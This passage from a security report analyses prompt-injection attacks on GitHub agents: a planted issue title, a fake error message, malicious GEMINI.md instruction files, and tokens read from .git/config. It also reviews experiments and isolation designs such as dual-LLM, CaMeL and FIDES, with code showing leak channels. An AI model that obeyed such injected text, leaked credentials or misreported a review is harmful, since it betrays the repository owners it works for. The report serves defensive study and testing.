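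For the fetch command, Anthropic wrote a wrapper, a small script that checks each request before passing it to GitHub's program. For viewing an issue, the script accepts exactly one argument, which must be all digits. It also fixes the host and repository, allows only four commands for viewing and searching, and rejects searches that name another repository or user. A hijacked agent could still encode part of a secret in a number, but the request would go to GitHub, where the attacker could not see it.

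The prompt had always contained a safe reference, but the fetch command also accepted other kinds, and a hijacked agent can replace the reference in its prompt. An operator therefore has to restrict the identifier again when the agent uses it. The wrapper does this, although it still lets the agent read any issue in the repository.

RyotaK, who has reported about 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, advises against letting strangers start these workflows even after the fixes. Cline removed its own triage workflows and says any replacement will be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using the shared cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity from GitHub Actions. When Cline revokes a credential, staff must now test that the credential itself has stopped working.

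### Comparing the two designs

Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, recommends that operators never put text from users directly into an agent's prompt. This would have kept the issue title out of Cline's prompt, but Anthropic's workflow already followed the advice. If Cline had deleted the title and left the issue number, its agent would probably have fetched the issue and read the same title, along with a description where the attacker could write more. The agent would still have had a shell and access to the cache.

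The inline labelling bot from the first chapter would have fared better than either bot because its model has no tools and can't read any secrets. If hijacked, it could mislabel an issue but do little else. The harm an attacker could do with the two real bots depended on their tools and the machine's environment, and both operators underestimated what those gave access to.

These mistakes extend beyond Cline and Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) describes several vendors' code-review tools in which an agent reads text from strangers on a machine that also has secrets, a shell and access to GitHub.

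Newer models would probably resist both injections more often. Khan's success rate applies to Claude Opus 4.5, and later Claude models in auto mode did far better in the August 2026 results. Even in late February, according to The Hacker News, a Claude-based code reviewer recognised and refused an injection from an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw. But switching to a better model does not separate a shared cache from a release workflow or remove secrets from the environment, so one successful hijack could still have the same consequences.

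| | Cline's bot | Anthropic's triage workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Title pasted into the prompt, beside the issue number | Repository name and issue number only; the agent fetched the text |
| Credential | GitHub token that could read the repository and write to issues | GitHub token that could edit issues; the environment also held the means to get a token that could change code |
| Tools | Shell, file reading and editing, web search and fetch | Reading, searching and updating issues; some shell commands ran without approval |
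| What failed | The agent ran a stranger's code, which could alter a cache that the release workflow trusted | The agent mistook a fetched description for an error, could read secrets and could publish them |
| Known harm | Unauthorised release on 17 February 2026, presumably through this route | None known through this route; RyotaK demonstrated it in test repositories |
| What would have stopped it | No shell for the agent, or no shared cache in the release workflow; revoking the right npm token would have prevented the February release | No secrets within the agent's reach, or no way to publish them: a tool that only sets labels, a fetch command that accepts only numbers and no public summary |

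## Whether models obey fetched text less than pasted text

The attacks on Cline's and Anthropic's bots show that both kinds of delivery can fail, but not which fails more often. There is a reasonable argument that fetched text is safer. It has three premises:

- An operator who pastes a stranger's text into a prompt puts it in the operator's or user's message, which the model is supposed to obey.
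- Text that the agent fetches arrives in a message marked as a tool result.
- Developers train models to give tool results less authority than those messages.

If all three hold, the same injection should work less often when the agent fetches it than when it is pasted. The most direct experiment supports this for ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Fetching's advantage is less certain against attackers who tailor injections to tool results, and it disappears when the harness loads a fetched file as instructions.

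### What security auditors recommend

*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for Aikido Security, describes the inline pattern that auditors want to eliminate, in which a workflow copies an issue's title and body into the prompt of an agent that has secrets and can edit issues. Daelman's main example was the triage workflow in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. In a private copy with test credentials, a malicious issue got the agent to write its Gemini key and GitHub token into the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

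Google's workflow already kept the title and body in environment variables, and its prompt referred to those variables by name. Daelman points out that this stops a stranger's text from running as a shell command but does not stop prompt injection, because the model still receives the text.

sisaku-security nevertheless recommends environment variables (with an instruction not to obey what they contain) or passing only the issue number.

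*Agentic Actions Auditor*, a set of auditing instructions for Claude Code from the security company Trail of Bits, lists both as attack routes, under the names "Env Var Intermediary" and "CLI Data Fetch". Trail of Bits considers environment variables the most commonly missed route, because reviewers look for outside text in the prompt and find none. In the other route, commands in a prompt fetch an attacker's content while the workflow runs. The severity guidance still rates direct insertion as more severe than either.

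The two auditors agree that the text reaches the model. sisaku-security says the model can read the variables when instructed to, and advises read-only tools for untrusted content even when the operator has built the prompt safely. The auditors disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. sisaku-security's check passes either arrangement, while Trail of Bits would report it and base the severity on who can start the agent and what it can do. Neither gives a success rate to support its judgement.

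Daelman is more pessimistic about fetching. Daelman found that if strangers can start Claude Code's GitHub action, an attacker can almost always leak a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetches the text with its own tools.

### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The results were uneven. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged. In another 2025 study, models learned shortcuts during such training instead of learning to recognise roles.

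More recent methods train models on large numbers of artificial conflicts. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) takes ordinary requests from a public dataset and uses GPT-5-mini to add further instructions, some compatible and some contradictory. Software assigns the instructions to levels of authority, wraps those at the tool level in XML or JSON, and determines which ones the model should follow. Each training example pairs a response that respects the ranking with one that violates it, and the model learns to prefer the one that respects it. Of the 43,380 examples, 30,594 contain a conflict.

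Ranking instructions by source does not stop an injection that conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an issue, and the issue contains a request to add a link at the end. A model can do both, so a rule that higher-ranked instructions win does not require it to ignore the request. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a stricter rule that covers this case. It defines five levels, with the model provider's rules at the top, and gives data and tool outputs at the bottom "zero instruction authority".

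Attackers can also lie about their privilege level. An example in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for frontier models, includes a demand for a secret PIN, labeled as a system instruction with priority 1,000. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on conflicts between numbered privilege levels that are explained in the prompt.

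The premise about training is therefore right about what developers are trying to achieve, but only an experiment can show whether the training makes fetched attacks fail more often.

### The same attack, pasted and fetched

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) kept the attack and the model the same and changed only where the text arrived. One part of their study used 24 attacks hidden in content such as an email. In the fetched version, the user asks for a summary of the latest email and the model retrieves it with a tool. In the pasted version, the user's message contains the email. The model has the same tools in both versions, and an attack succeeds only if the model makes the tool call the attacker wants.

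Each model faced each attack three times in each version, for a total of 72 runs per version:

| Model | Successful attacks, pasted | Successful attacks, fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 50 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 1 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 4 |
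| GLM 4.6 | 5 | 0 |
| All ten models | 250 of 720 (34.7%) | 84 of 720 (11.7%) |

Fetched attacks succeeded about a third as often as pasted ones overall, and less often in every model, although the difference for Llama is small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that fetching helps. The size of the benefit is less certain because the 720 runs repeat only 24 attacks. All 24 were fixed English texts tested in short sessions, and the study included no closed frontier models.

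The experiment also tested a fairly weak version of pasting. The user's message introduced the text as an email, but the experiment did not test strong markers around it or a warning not to obey it. OpenAI's rules give no authority to quoted text in a user message or to tool results. In Panthi and colleagues' editing tasks, markers greatly reduced errors. An operator might get much of the same benefit by marking pasted text properly, without giving the agent a credential.

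Giving a model tools made attacks succeed more often even when the attack stayed in the user's message. Across all the attack types in the study, the success rate rose from 24.3% to 52.5% for models whose makers advertise them for agent work, and from 54.0% to 77.7% for the others. The study scored the two conditions differently, so these increases are approximate. They still matter for a labelling bot, which needs at least one tool to fetch its text but none if the text is inline.

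The model also reads a fetch tool's description before it chooses a tool. If the tool comes from someone else's MCP server, that person writes the description. Syed and Yasaei found that attacks in tool descriptions succeeded much more often than attacks in tool results (53.3% versus 6.7% for the models advertised for agent work), but they used different attacks in each place.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical attacks in tool results and tool descriptions and found a less consistent pattern. They tested 13 models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks such as banking and office work. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the attacks in tool results and 74.6% of those in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% in results and 6.8% in descriptions. GPT-5.4 followed none in results, but between 18% and 41% in descriptions,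 depending on the type of task. Between results and descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models reversed order in the safety ranking.

GPT-4.1 shows that a model can readily obey instructions in a tool result, so an operator should test the particular model. A low attack success rate for fetched text is also weak evidence that the tool's description is safe. Markers around tool results did not help much in this study either. In a smaller test with three models, they reduced the success rate only from 18.1% to 17.4%, while repeating the user's request reduced it to 10.4%.

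### Attacks written for tool results

A controlled comparison has to use the same text for the pasted and fetched cases, but a real attacker can choose text that suits how it will arrive. The fake error message that hijacked Anthropic's triage bot suited a tool result, where agents expect to find errors.

Ye and colleagues also tested an agent that had a shell and a file of secrets and was asked to summarise a web page. An ordinary injection in the page succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts for every model except GPT-OSS 20B, where it succeeded in 26%. The researchers then added forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's private notes, that justified sending the file away. The success rate rose to between 56% and 70% across the models, even though the page still arrived as a tool result.

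Their probes suggest why the label gave so little protection. When the researchers tagged real user messages as tool results, four models still represented them mostly as user text. The average score was 76% to 88% for user text and never more than 20% for tool output. Writing that a passage came from the user also had an effect. Such claims appeared in 24% of the templates tested, but in all of the 5% where the model most strongly represented the attacker's command as user text.

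In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a different test and found a clearer internal distinction. They gave two small models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. Probes told the two apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. Both versions were in user messages, so this does not contradict the result for tool tags.

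The researchers then altered the part of one model's internal state that encoded the distinction between instructions and data. Altering it at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, but altering it at layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of the choices. A model can thus represent the distinction at layers before it has much influence on what the model does, so finding it inside a model is not enough to show that the model will resist an attack.

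The strongest attackers revise their text after seeing how the agent responds. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests an automated version of this. One model writes injections for tool results, a second scores the agent's response, and the first tries again. Across 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal, the method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Against GPT-5 it succeeded about 5% of the time, and 30% when the attacker had four independent attempts. These two figures probably count success differently, since four attempts at 5% each could succeed in at most 20% of cases. Attacks developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5.

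GPT-5 is no longer current, and the August 2026 test of newer Claude models, with 720 failed attempts, suggests considerable progress. But none of these results compares pasted with fetched text under an attacker who adapts to each. A better experiment would give the attacker equal time to optimise against three versions of an agent with the same model, task and tools: one given plain pasted text, one given clearly marked pasted text, and one that fetches the text. The researchers should count only runs in which the agent read the text.

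Such an experiment would need many runs for the newest models. If pasted attacks succeeded 1% of the time and fetched ones a third as often, it would need about 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Fetched files that became instructions

The harness decides where each text goes in the context, so fetched text doesn't always arrive as a tool result. For example, before a coding agent reviews a pull request, the workflow usually copies the repository's files, including the proposed changes, onto the machine. The harness then looks for a file with the project's instructions for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `GEMINI.md` for Gemini CLI. A stranger can add or change that file in the pull request, and the harness loads it as instructions from the operator.

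*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real GitHub workflows. For each run, the researchers' software created a temporary repository, submitted a malicious contribution or issue, let GitHub run the agent and checked the result. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs for each combination of attack, workflow and model. Of the 23 attack scenarios they counted across these workflows, 15 succeeded against at least one model, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. On GitHub, all five runs of each combination had the same outcome.

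One comparison used the same instruction in two places. The instruction was to reveal the key with which Gemini CLI calls its model. In the pull request's description, it failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models. In `GEMINI.md`, it succeeded in all five runs with each of them. (The researchers had changed the workflow's trigger so that outside pull requests could reach secrets, an option that Google documents with a warning.)

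Another attack needed neither secrets nor a shell. The pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed code of that kind. Claude's review did not mention the flaw, but Claude reported it when the researchers left out the instruction file.

Seven of the nine models tested obeyed attacks in instruction files. For each of these seven, the researchers tried two attacks, placing each in an instruction file and in a pull request's description. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the attack worked only in the instruction file, and in the other four it worked in both places. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks in both places, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, obeyed both attacks in the instruction file. Wording made little difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 20 paraphrases of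 the instruction-file attacks succeeded, and all 20 paraphrases of the description attacks failed.

These results do not compare pasted text with ordinary tool results. Isbarov and colleagues describe the pull request's text as pasted into the prompt, but Claude's review workflow could also fetch it with a command, so some of it may have arrived as a tool result. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The study does clearly show that fetched text can end up with more authority than the pull request description beside it. Once the harness has loaded a stranger's file as project instructions, the model cannot reliably tell it from the owner's.

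The platform affects the outcome too. When the researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, the versions placed in instruction files succeeded in every run. The versions placed in descriptions failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but one of them leaked a token in all five runs on Hugging Face.

#### Tokens left by the checkout

By default, GitHub's standard checkout step also saves the job's GitHub token in the repository's settings file, `.git/config`, where an agent that can read files may find it. In the Codex workflow, a malicious description got GPT-4o mini to post this token in a public comment in all five runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did not comply. Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout step from saving the token.

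Simulated tests can miss an attack like this because the simulated machine has no such token to find. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted only 4 of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted no successes. Their predictions still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo's (79.7% against 73.9%) because most of the attacks failed.

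The errors in the other direction came from protections that the simulators lacked, such as blocked network connections. The AgentDojo success rates in the earlier experiments are therefore useful for comparing how models respond to injected text, but they do not measure what an attacker could steal from a particular machine.

#### What reduced the attacks

The researchers tried several defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still complete five legitimate reviews:

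| Defence | Legitimate reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Do not save the checkout token | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Delete Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 |
| All three of the above | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four of the above | 3 | 0 |

Not saving the token was the only defence that had no drawback. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack, but the agent then can't review strangers' contributions, and reviewing those may be the reason for having it. Two attacks still worked with the first three defences combined. One misled the reviewer through the description, and the other used a very long description to run up the owner's bill, at about $1.11 per pull request.

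Deleting Markdown files blocks the instruction files used in these tests, but Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test whether attackers could inject instructions through either of these. They recommend keeping every file that configures the agent out of untrusted checkouts, though the list of such files grows as providers add features. A bot that only labels issues can avoid the problem by not checking out untrusted code, since a tool like `get_issue` returns the issue's text without putting files where the harness might load them.

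## References that the planning model never opens

In the attacks and experiments so far, the model that chose the agent's actions also read the untrusted text, so the operator had to rely on it to ignore any instructions in that text. A stronger form of delivery by reference gives this planning model only handles and has a quarantined model with no tools read the text. An injection may still fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an answer.

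### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison proposed this division in April 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it more exactly. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, calls the quarantined model and stores the results in variables. The planning model receives only the variables' names. When it passes a name to a tool, the orchestrator dereferences it by substituting the content during the call.

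Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this as one of six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. In a simpler pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything. If the user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the contents of that email but cannot make the agent send a second one. Another pattern uses a separate quarantined model for each document, for example to decide which files are invoices. A malicious file can cause its own misclassification as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the other files are classified.

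The inline labelling bot from the first chapter works much like this. Its model is in effect quarantined, and the bot needs no planning model because a programmer wrote the plan in advance. A planning model becomes useful when requests vary too much for a fixed plan.

### One task, line by line

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the maintainer a summary of issue 123. The planning model writes this plan before anyone fetches the issue:

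```
x = get_issue(123)
y = ask_quarantined("Summarise this bug report.", x)
send_email("maintainer@example.org", y)
```

| Line | What the models read | Credential | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_issue` | The planning model gets the name `x`. Neither model reads the issue yet. | The issue tool's GitHub token | The number 123 came from the user's request |
| `ask_quarantined` | The quarantined model reads the prompt and the issue. The planning model gets the name `y`. | Only the harness's key for calling the model | None, since this line changes nothing outside the run; `y` counts as untrusted because `x` does |
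| `send_email` | Neither model reads anything new. The email tool receives the summary. | The email tool's credential | The address came from the user's request, and the maintainer may read everything that went into `y` |

The checks in the last column come from CaMeL and FIDES, two later systems that build on the pattern.

If issue 123 contains an instruction to email the repository's secrets to an outsider, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it has no secrets and no email tool. The fake error message that hijacked Anthropic's triage bot would also have failed, because the model that could run commands would never have read it. The attacker can still control the summary. It might describe a serious bug as harmless or link to a malicious page, and the maintainer would receive it from a trusted agent. If another agent reads the maintainer's email, the summary is untrusted text for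 that agent too.

Splitting the models does not protect the arguments of a planned call. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the contact person named in the issue, the quarantined model would extract the address into a third variable, `z`, and the plan would then call `send_email(z, y)`. An attacker who wrote the issue could choose the recipient without adding any call to the plan.

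The quarantined model can also leak anything else that the plan gives it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an agent that gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and a stranger's email, has it draft a reply, and sends that reply to the stranger. An injection in the email gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in the reply, so the stranger receives them even though the agent makes exactly the call it planned.

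### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses both problems by recording each value's origin. The planning model writes the whole plan as a program in a subset of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a policy.

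In the plan for issue 123, the summary `y` inherits the issue's untrusted tag, while the maintainer's address is trusted because it was in the program from the start. A policy for `send_email` can therefore accept an untrusted body but reject an untrusted address. That policy would block the version of the plan that takes the recipient from the issue.

Dongol also tested the agent with the private notes after adding tags like CaMeL's. The reply inherits the private tag from the notes, so the software refuses to send it to the stranger. Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove that this agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the software also refuses honest replies, because the notes went into them too and it cannot distinguish them from replies that leak the notes. The rejected request must also stay hidden from the stranger, who could otherwise read the notes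 in it, for example through an error message that repeats the request.

### FIDES: labels and hidden variables

FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, works within the ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses one call at a time. Every piece of data has two labels:

- The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. A combination of several pieces is untrusted if any of them is.
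- The confidentiality label can be a set of people who may read the data. Only people who may read every piece may read the combination, so the software takes the intersection of the sets.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who is asking about them. Anything the agent now writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. The rule that limits a hijacked agent therefore also catches honest mistakes when no attacker is involved.

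The planning model's context has labels too, which combine the labels of everything in it. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks each part and hides it in a variable only if showing it would make the context's labels more restrictive. The planning model might see an issue's number and date but only variable names for its title and body. FIDES is less strict than the original pattern, so the planning model has more information to use.

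FIDES can apply two policies before a tool call with consequences. The first requires the call to be trusted, meaning that the planning model had read nothing untrusted when it chose the call. This policy can also cover individual arguments, so that an email needs a trusted recipient but may have an untrusted body. The second policy applies to tools that send data out, and allows a call only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

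The planning model can open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the first policy blocks most of what it could do next. It can instead ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The software restricts the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list.

An operator can then show the planning model such an answer without taking away its tools, because the answer carries so little information. A yes-or-no answer gives the text's author at most one bit of influence, and a choice among *n* options gives at most log₂ *n* bits. The labelling bot's three labels allow about 1.6 bits, which is too little for an instruction but enough for the author to cause a wrong label. The limit applies to each answer, so twenty yes-or-no questions about one issue give the issue's author up to 20 bits.

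*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls this rule defensible but hard to audit. When the software lets a small value through, a reviewer cannot tell from that run whether it was harmless or a leak.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The first four columns of figures show how many tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

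| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Across the four areas, the undefended agent completed an average of 84% of tasks, and FIDES with its checks completed 50%. An agent with labels and checks but no hidden variables completed 42%, so hiding the untrusted text recovered only a small part of the loss. Some of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted data into its context. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better and raised FIDES's score on the travel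 tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

The count of zero successful attacks needs some qualification. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a real operator has to label the data before knowing where attackers will put their text. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but the researchers read them and judged that none was a real violation. Across all the agents, the cases they excluded this way included attacks that only changed the text of an answer, which these designs are not meant to prevent.

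Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, three times per task:

| CaMeL on the banking tasks | Runs completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policy checks off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

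These runs have no undefended baseline, since CaMeL still separates the two models when its checks are off. The closest comparison is Costa and colleagues' undefended GPT-4o agent, which completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, but 48 attacks on it succeeded. The samples are small (16 different tasks), so the completion rates are uncertain by 20 percentage points or more in either direction. Still, the checks fairly clearly reduce task completion, and not only in banking. Garby and colleagues cite a result of 7 out of 21 on the Slack tasks for CaMeL with its checks on.

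The separation stopped nearly all of these attacks by itself. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required a tool call or file read that a legitimate plan would never include. The policy checks matter for the other 47, where a planned call could serve the attacker. Few of those attacks succeeded even with the checks off. But AgentDojo's attacks target ordinary agents, and someone who wrote attacks for the quarantined model would probably do better.

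### Plans that branch on untrusted content

Tags that follow data from one value to the next can miss information that passes through a decision. Dongol's example, again with private notes and a stranger's email, is roughly this:

```
a = ask_quarantined("Answer 1 or 0.", notes, email)
if a == 1: send(stranger, "1")
else:      send(stranger, "0")
```

The answer `a` is private because the notes were used to produce it. The messages "1" and "0" are constants from the plan, so they are public and either one passes the check. An injection in the email can make the quarantined model answer 1 only if the notes contain a particular fact, and the message then tells the stranger whether they do. Dongol compares each agent with one that runs the same plan but has a model that never obeys injected text, and calls an agent secure if an injection reveals only what the second agent could also reveal.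 This agent is not secure by that definition, because a model that ignored the injection would base its answer only on the email.

In this example the tags work as in CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tags a value with the conditions that led to it and is meant to close this gap. Dongol did not test it, but Garby and colleagues found a leak that remains when CaMeL tracks conditions. In a version of their example, an outsider should not learn whether a bank balance is above some threshold:

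```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret tag. The interpreter then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and untagged. The last condition looks public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold. An interpreter that only tags what it executes cannot catch this, because the information is in the line it skipped. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

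An honest user's request would rarely lead to a program like that. Two other gaps that Garby and colleagues found seem more likely to matter in practice. First, CaMeL treats text as trusted if the program builds it by inserting an untrusted value into a fixed string, which is an ordinary way to write a message or an address. Second, when a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write a new one, and the part of CaMeL that tracks tags doesn't cover this retry loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the loop lets an attacker collect many bits.

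FIDES leaves the branching gap open by design. It guarantees only that secret data does not flow directly into a public output, so someone who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer something about that data. To prevent this, the software would have to block nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

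Garby and colleagues' solution is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every step, including branches and model calls, updates the labels. They proved in the proof checker Lean that secret data cannot affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. The proof also covers programs that a model writes during the run. Their test agent, Randori, avoids CaMeL's retry problem by first trying its program on a simulated bank, so errors in real data never influence how the planning model rewrites the program.

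### Tasks whose next step depends on the content

Many useful tasks require branching. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of actions completes it whatever the data are. Emailing a summary of issue 123 is data independent because the steps are the same whatever the issue says. Carrying out today's items on a to-do list is not, because the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data dependent, including more than two-fifths of the banking and Slack tasks.

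Some of these tasks need only a small answer. In one of their examples, a user wants the agent to check recent emails and create a calendar event if someone has requested a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no. If the planning model sees yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A stranger can put a false event in the calendar but cannot reach any other tool. (The AgentDojo tests did not include these restricted answers, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of the tasks.)

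The quarantined model could also choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. Every action on the list must then be safe for a stranger to trigger. Forwarding the email is unsafe if the stranger can also choose the recipient.

In CaMeL's tests, the separation failed when a plan allowed too many actions. One banking task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction named. Injected text cannot add actions to a plan, but this plan already contained every action, so attacks succeeded in two runs.

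Other tasks can't be reduced to a small answer. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the untrusted file has to supply the payee and the amount. FIDES and CaMeL block such a payment when their policies are on, which explains many of their failures on banking tasks. Randori lets the planning model mark specific values as trusted, but only in the plan, before the content is read. Using GPT-5.2 with all checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL. With two of the other models tested, it completed five or six fewer runs when the researchers removed the option to mark values as trusted.

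Across 1,296 attacked runs with three models, two attacks on Randori succeeded. Both were on the bill task, where the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Labels cannot distinguish the attacker's request from a genuine one, because the user told the agent to do what the file says and the attacker controlled the file. The same kind of attack was one of only two that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and the CaMeL paper considered it out of scope. The obvious remedy is to ask the user to confirm the payee and amount, but this helps only if the user reads them.

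### Who uses these designs

An August 2026 SC Media article from the security company Sophos reported that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. This was nearly right, though Microsoft had already released a version of FIDES.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Once a developer turns it on, by default it replaces every untrusted tool result with a variable name, and a separate model with no tools processes the content. Microsoft's example is an issue-triage agent that can also read and write files and post comments. If the developer lets the main model read the issue directly and an injection gets it to open a file of secrets, the context becomes private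 and the software blocks the public comment that would have revealed the secrets.

Operators should check some details in Microsoft's documentation for the feature, which so far works only in Python. The main model can open a variable with an inspection tool, even in an untrusted context. The quarantined model's answer is supposed to go back into a variable, but the documentation also describes the main model reasoning over the summary. If the main model does read a free-text summary, an instruction could survive in it, and the label checks would then be the only firm protection.

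In May, the software also treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. The documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public. A developer can therefore safely forget to label a tool that returns strangers' text, but secrets returned by an unlabelled tool would still be treated as public.

GitHub's tools have partial support. According to *Information-flow control*, GitHub Copilot CLI can track labels for the whole context and check them before some calls, but only if the user sets an experimental flag. As Microsoft describes it, this tracking does not hide the text from the planning model. GitHub's MCP server can label the content it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public repository and trusted if it comes from a private one. The trusted label is wrong for a private repository where a company files its customers' bug reports, because outsiders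 who cannot see the repository wrote the text.

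## How narrow a read credential can be

Fetching an issue by reference requires a credential even when the planning model never reads the issue, because some tool still has to open it. Most credentials give access to far more than the item the task concerns, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use all of that access.

### Counting the extra exposure

Suppose a company has 200 repositories with 400,000 issues in total, 5,000 of them in a repository called `widgets`. An agent has to label one issue in `widgets`. Its extra exposure is the number of non-public issues it can read but does not need for the task.

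| How the agent gets the issue | Issues it can read | Extra exposure if `widgets` is private | Extra exposure if `widgets` is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into the prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credential for that issue only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token for all issues in `widgets` | 5,000 | 4,999 | 0 |
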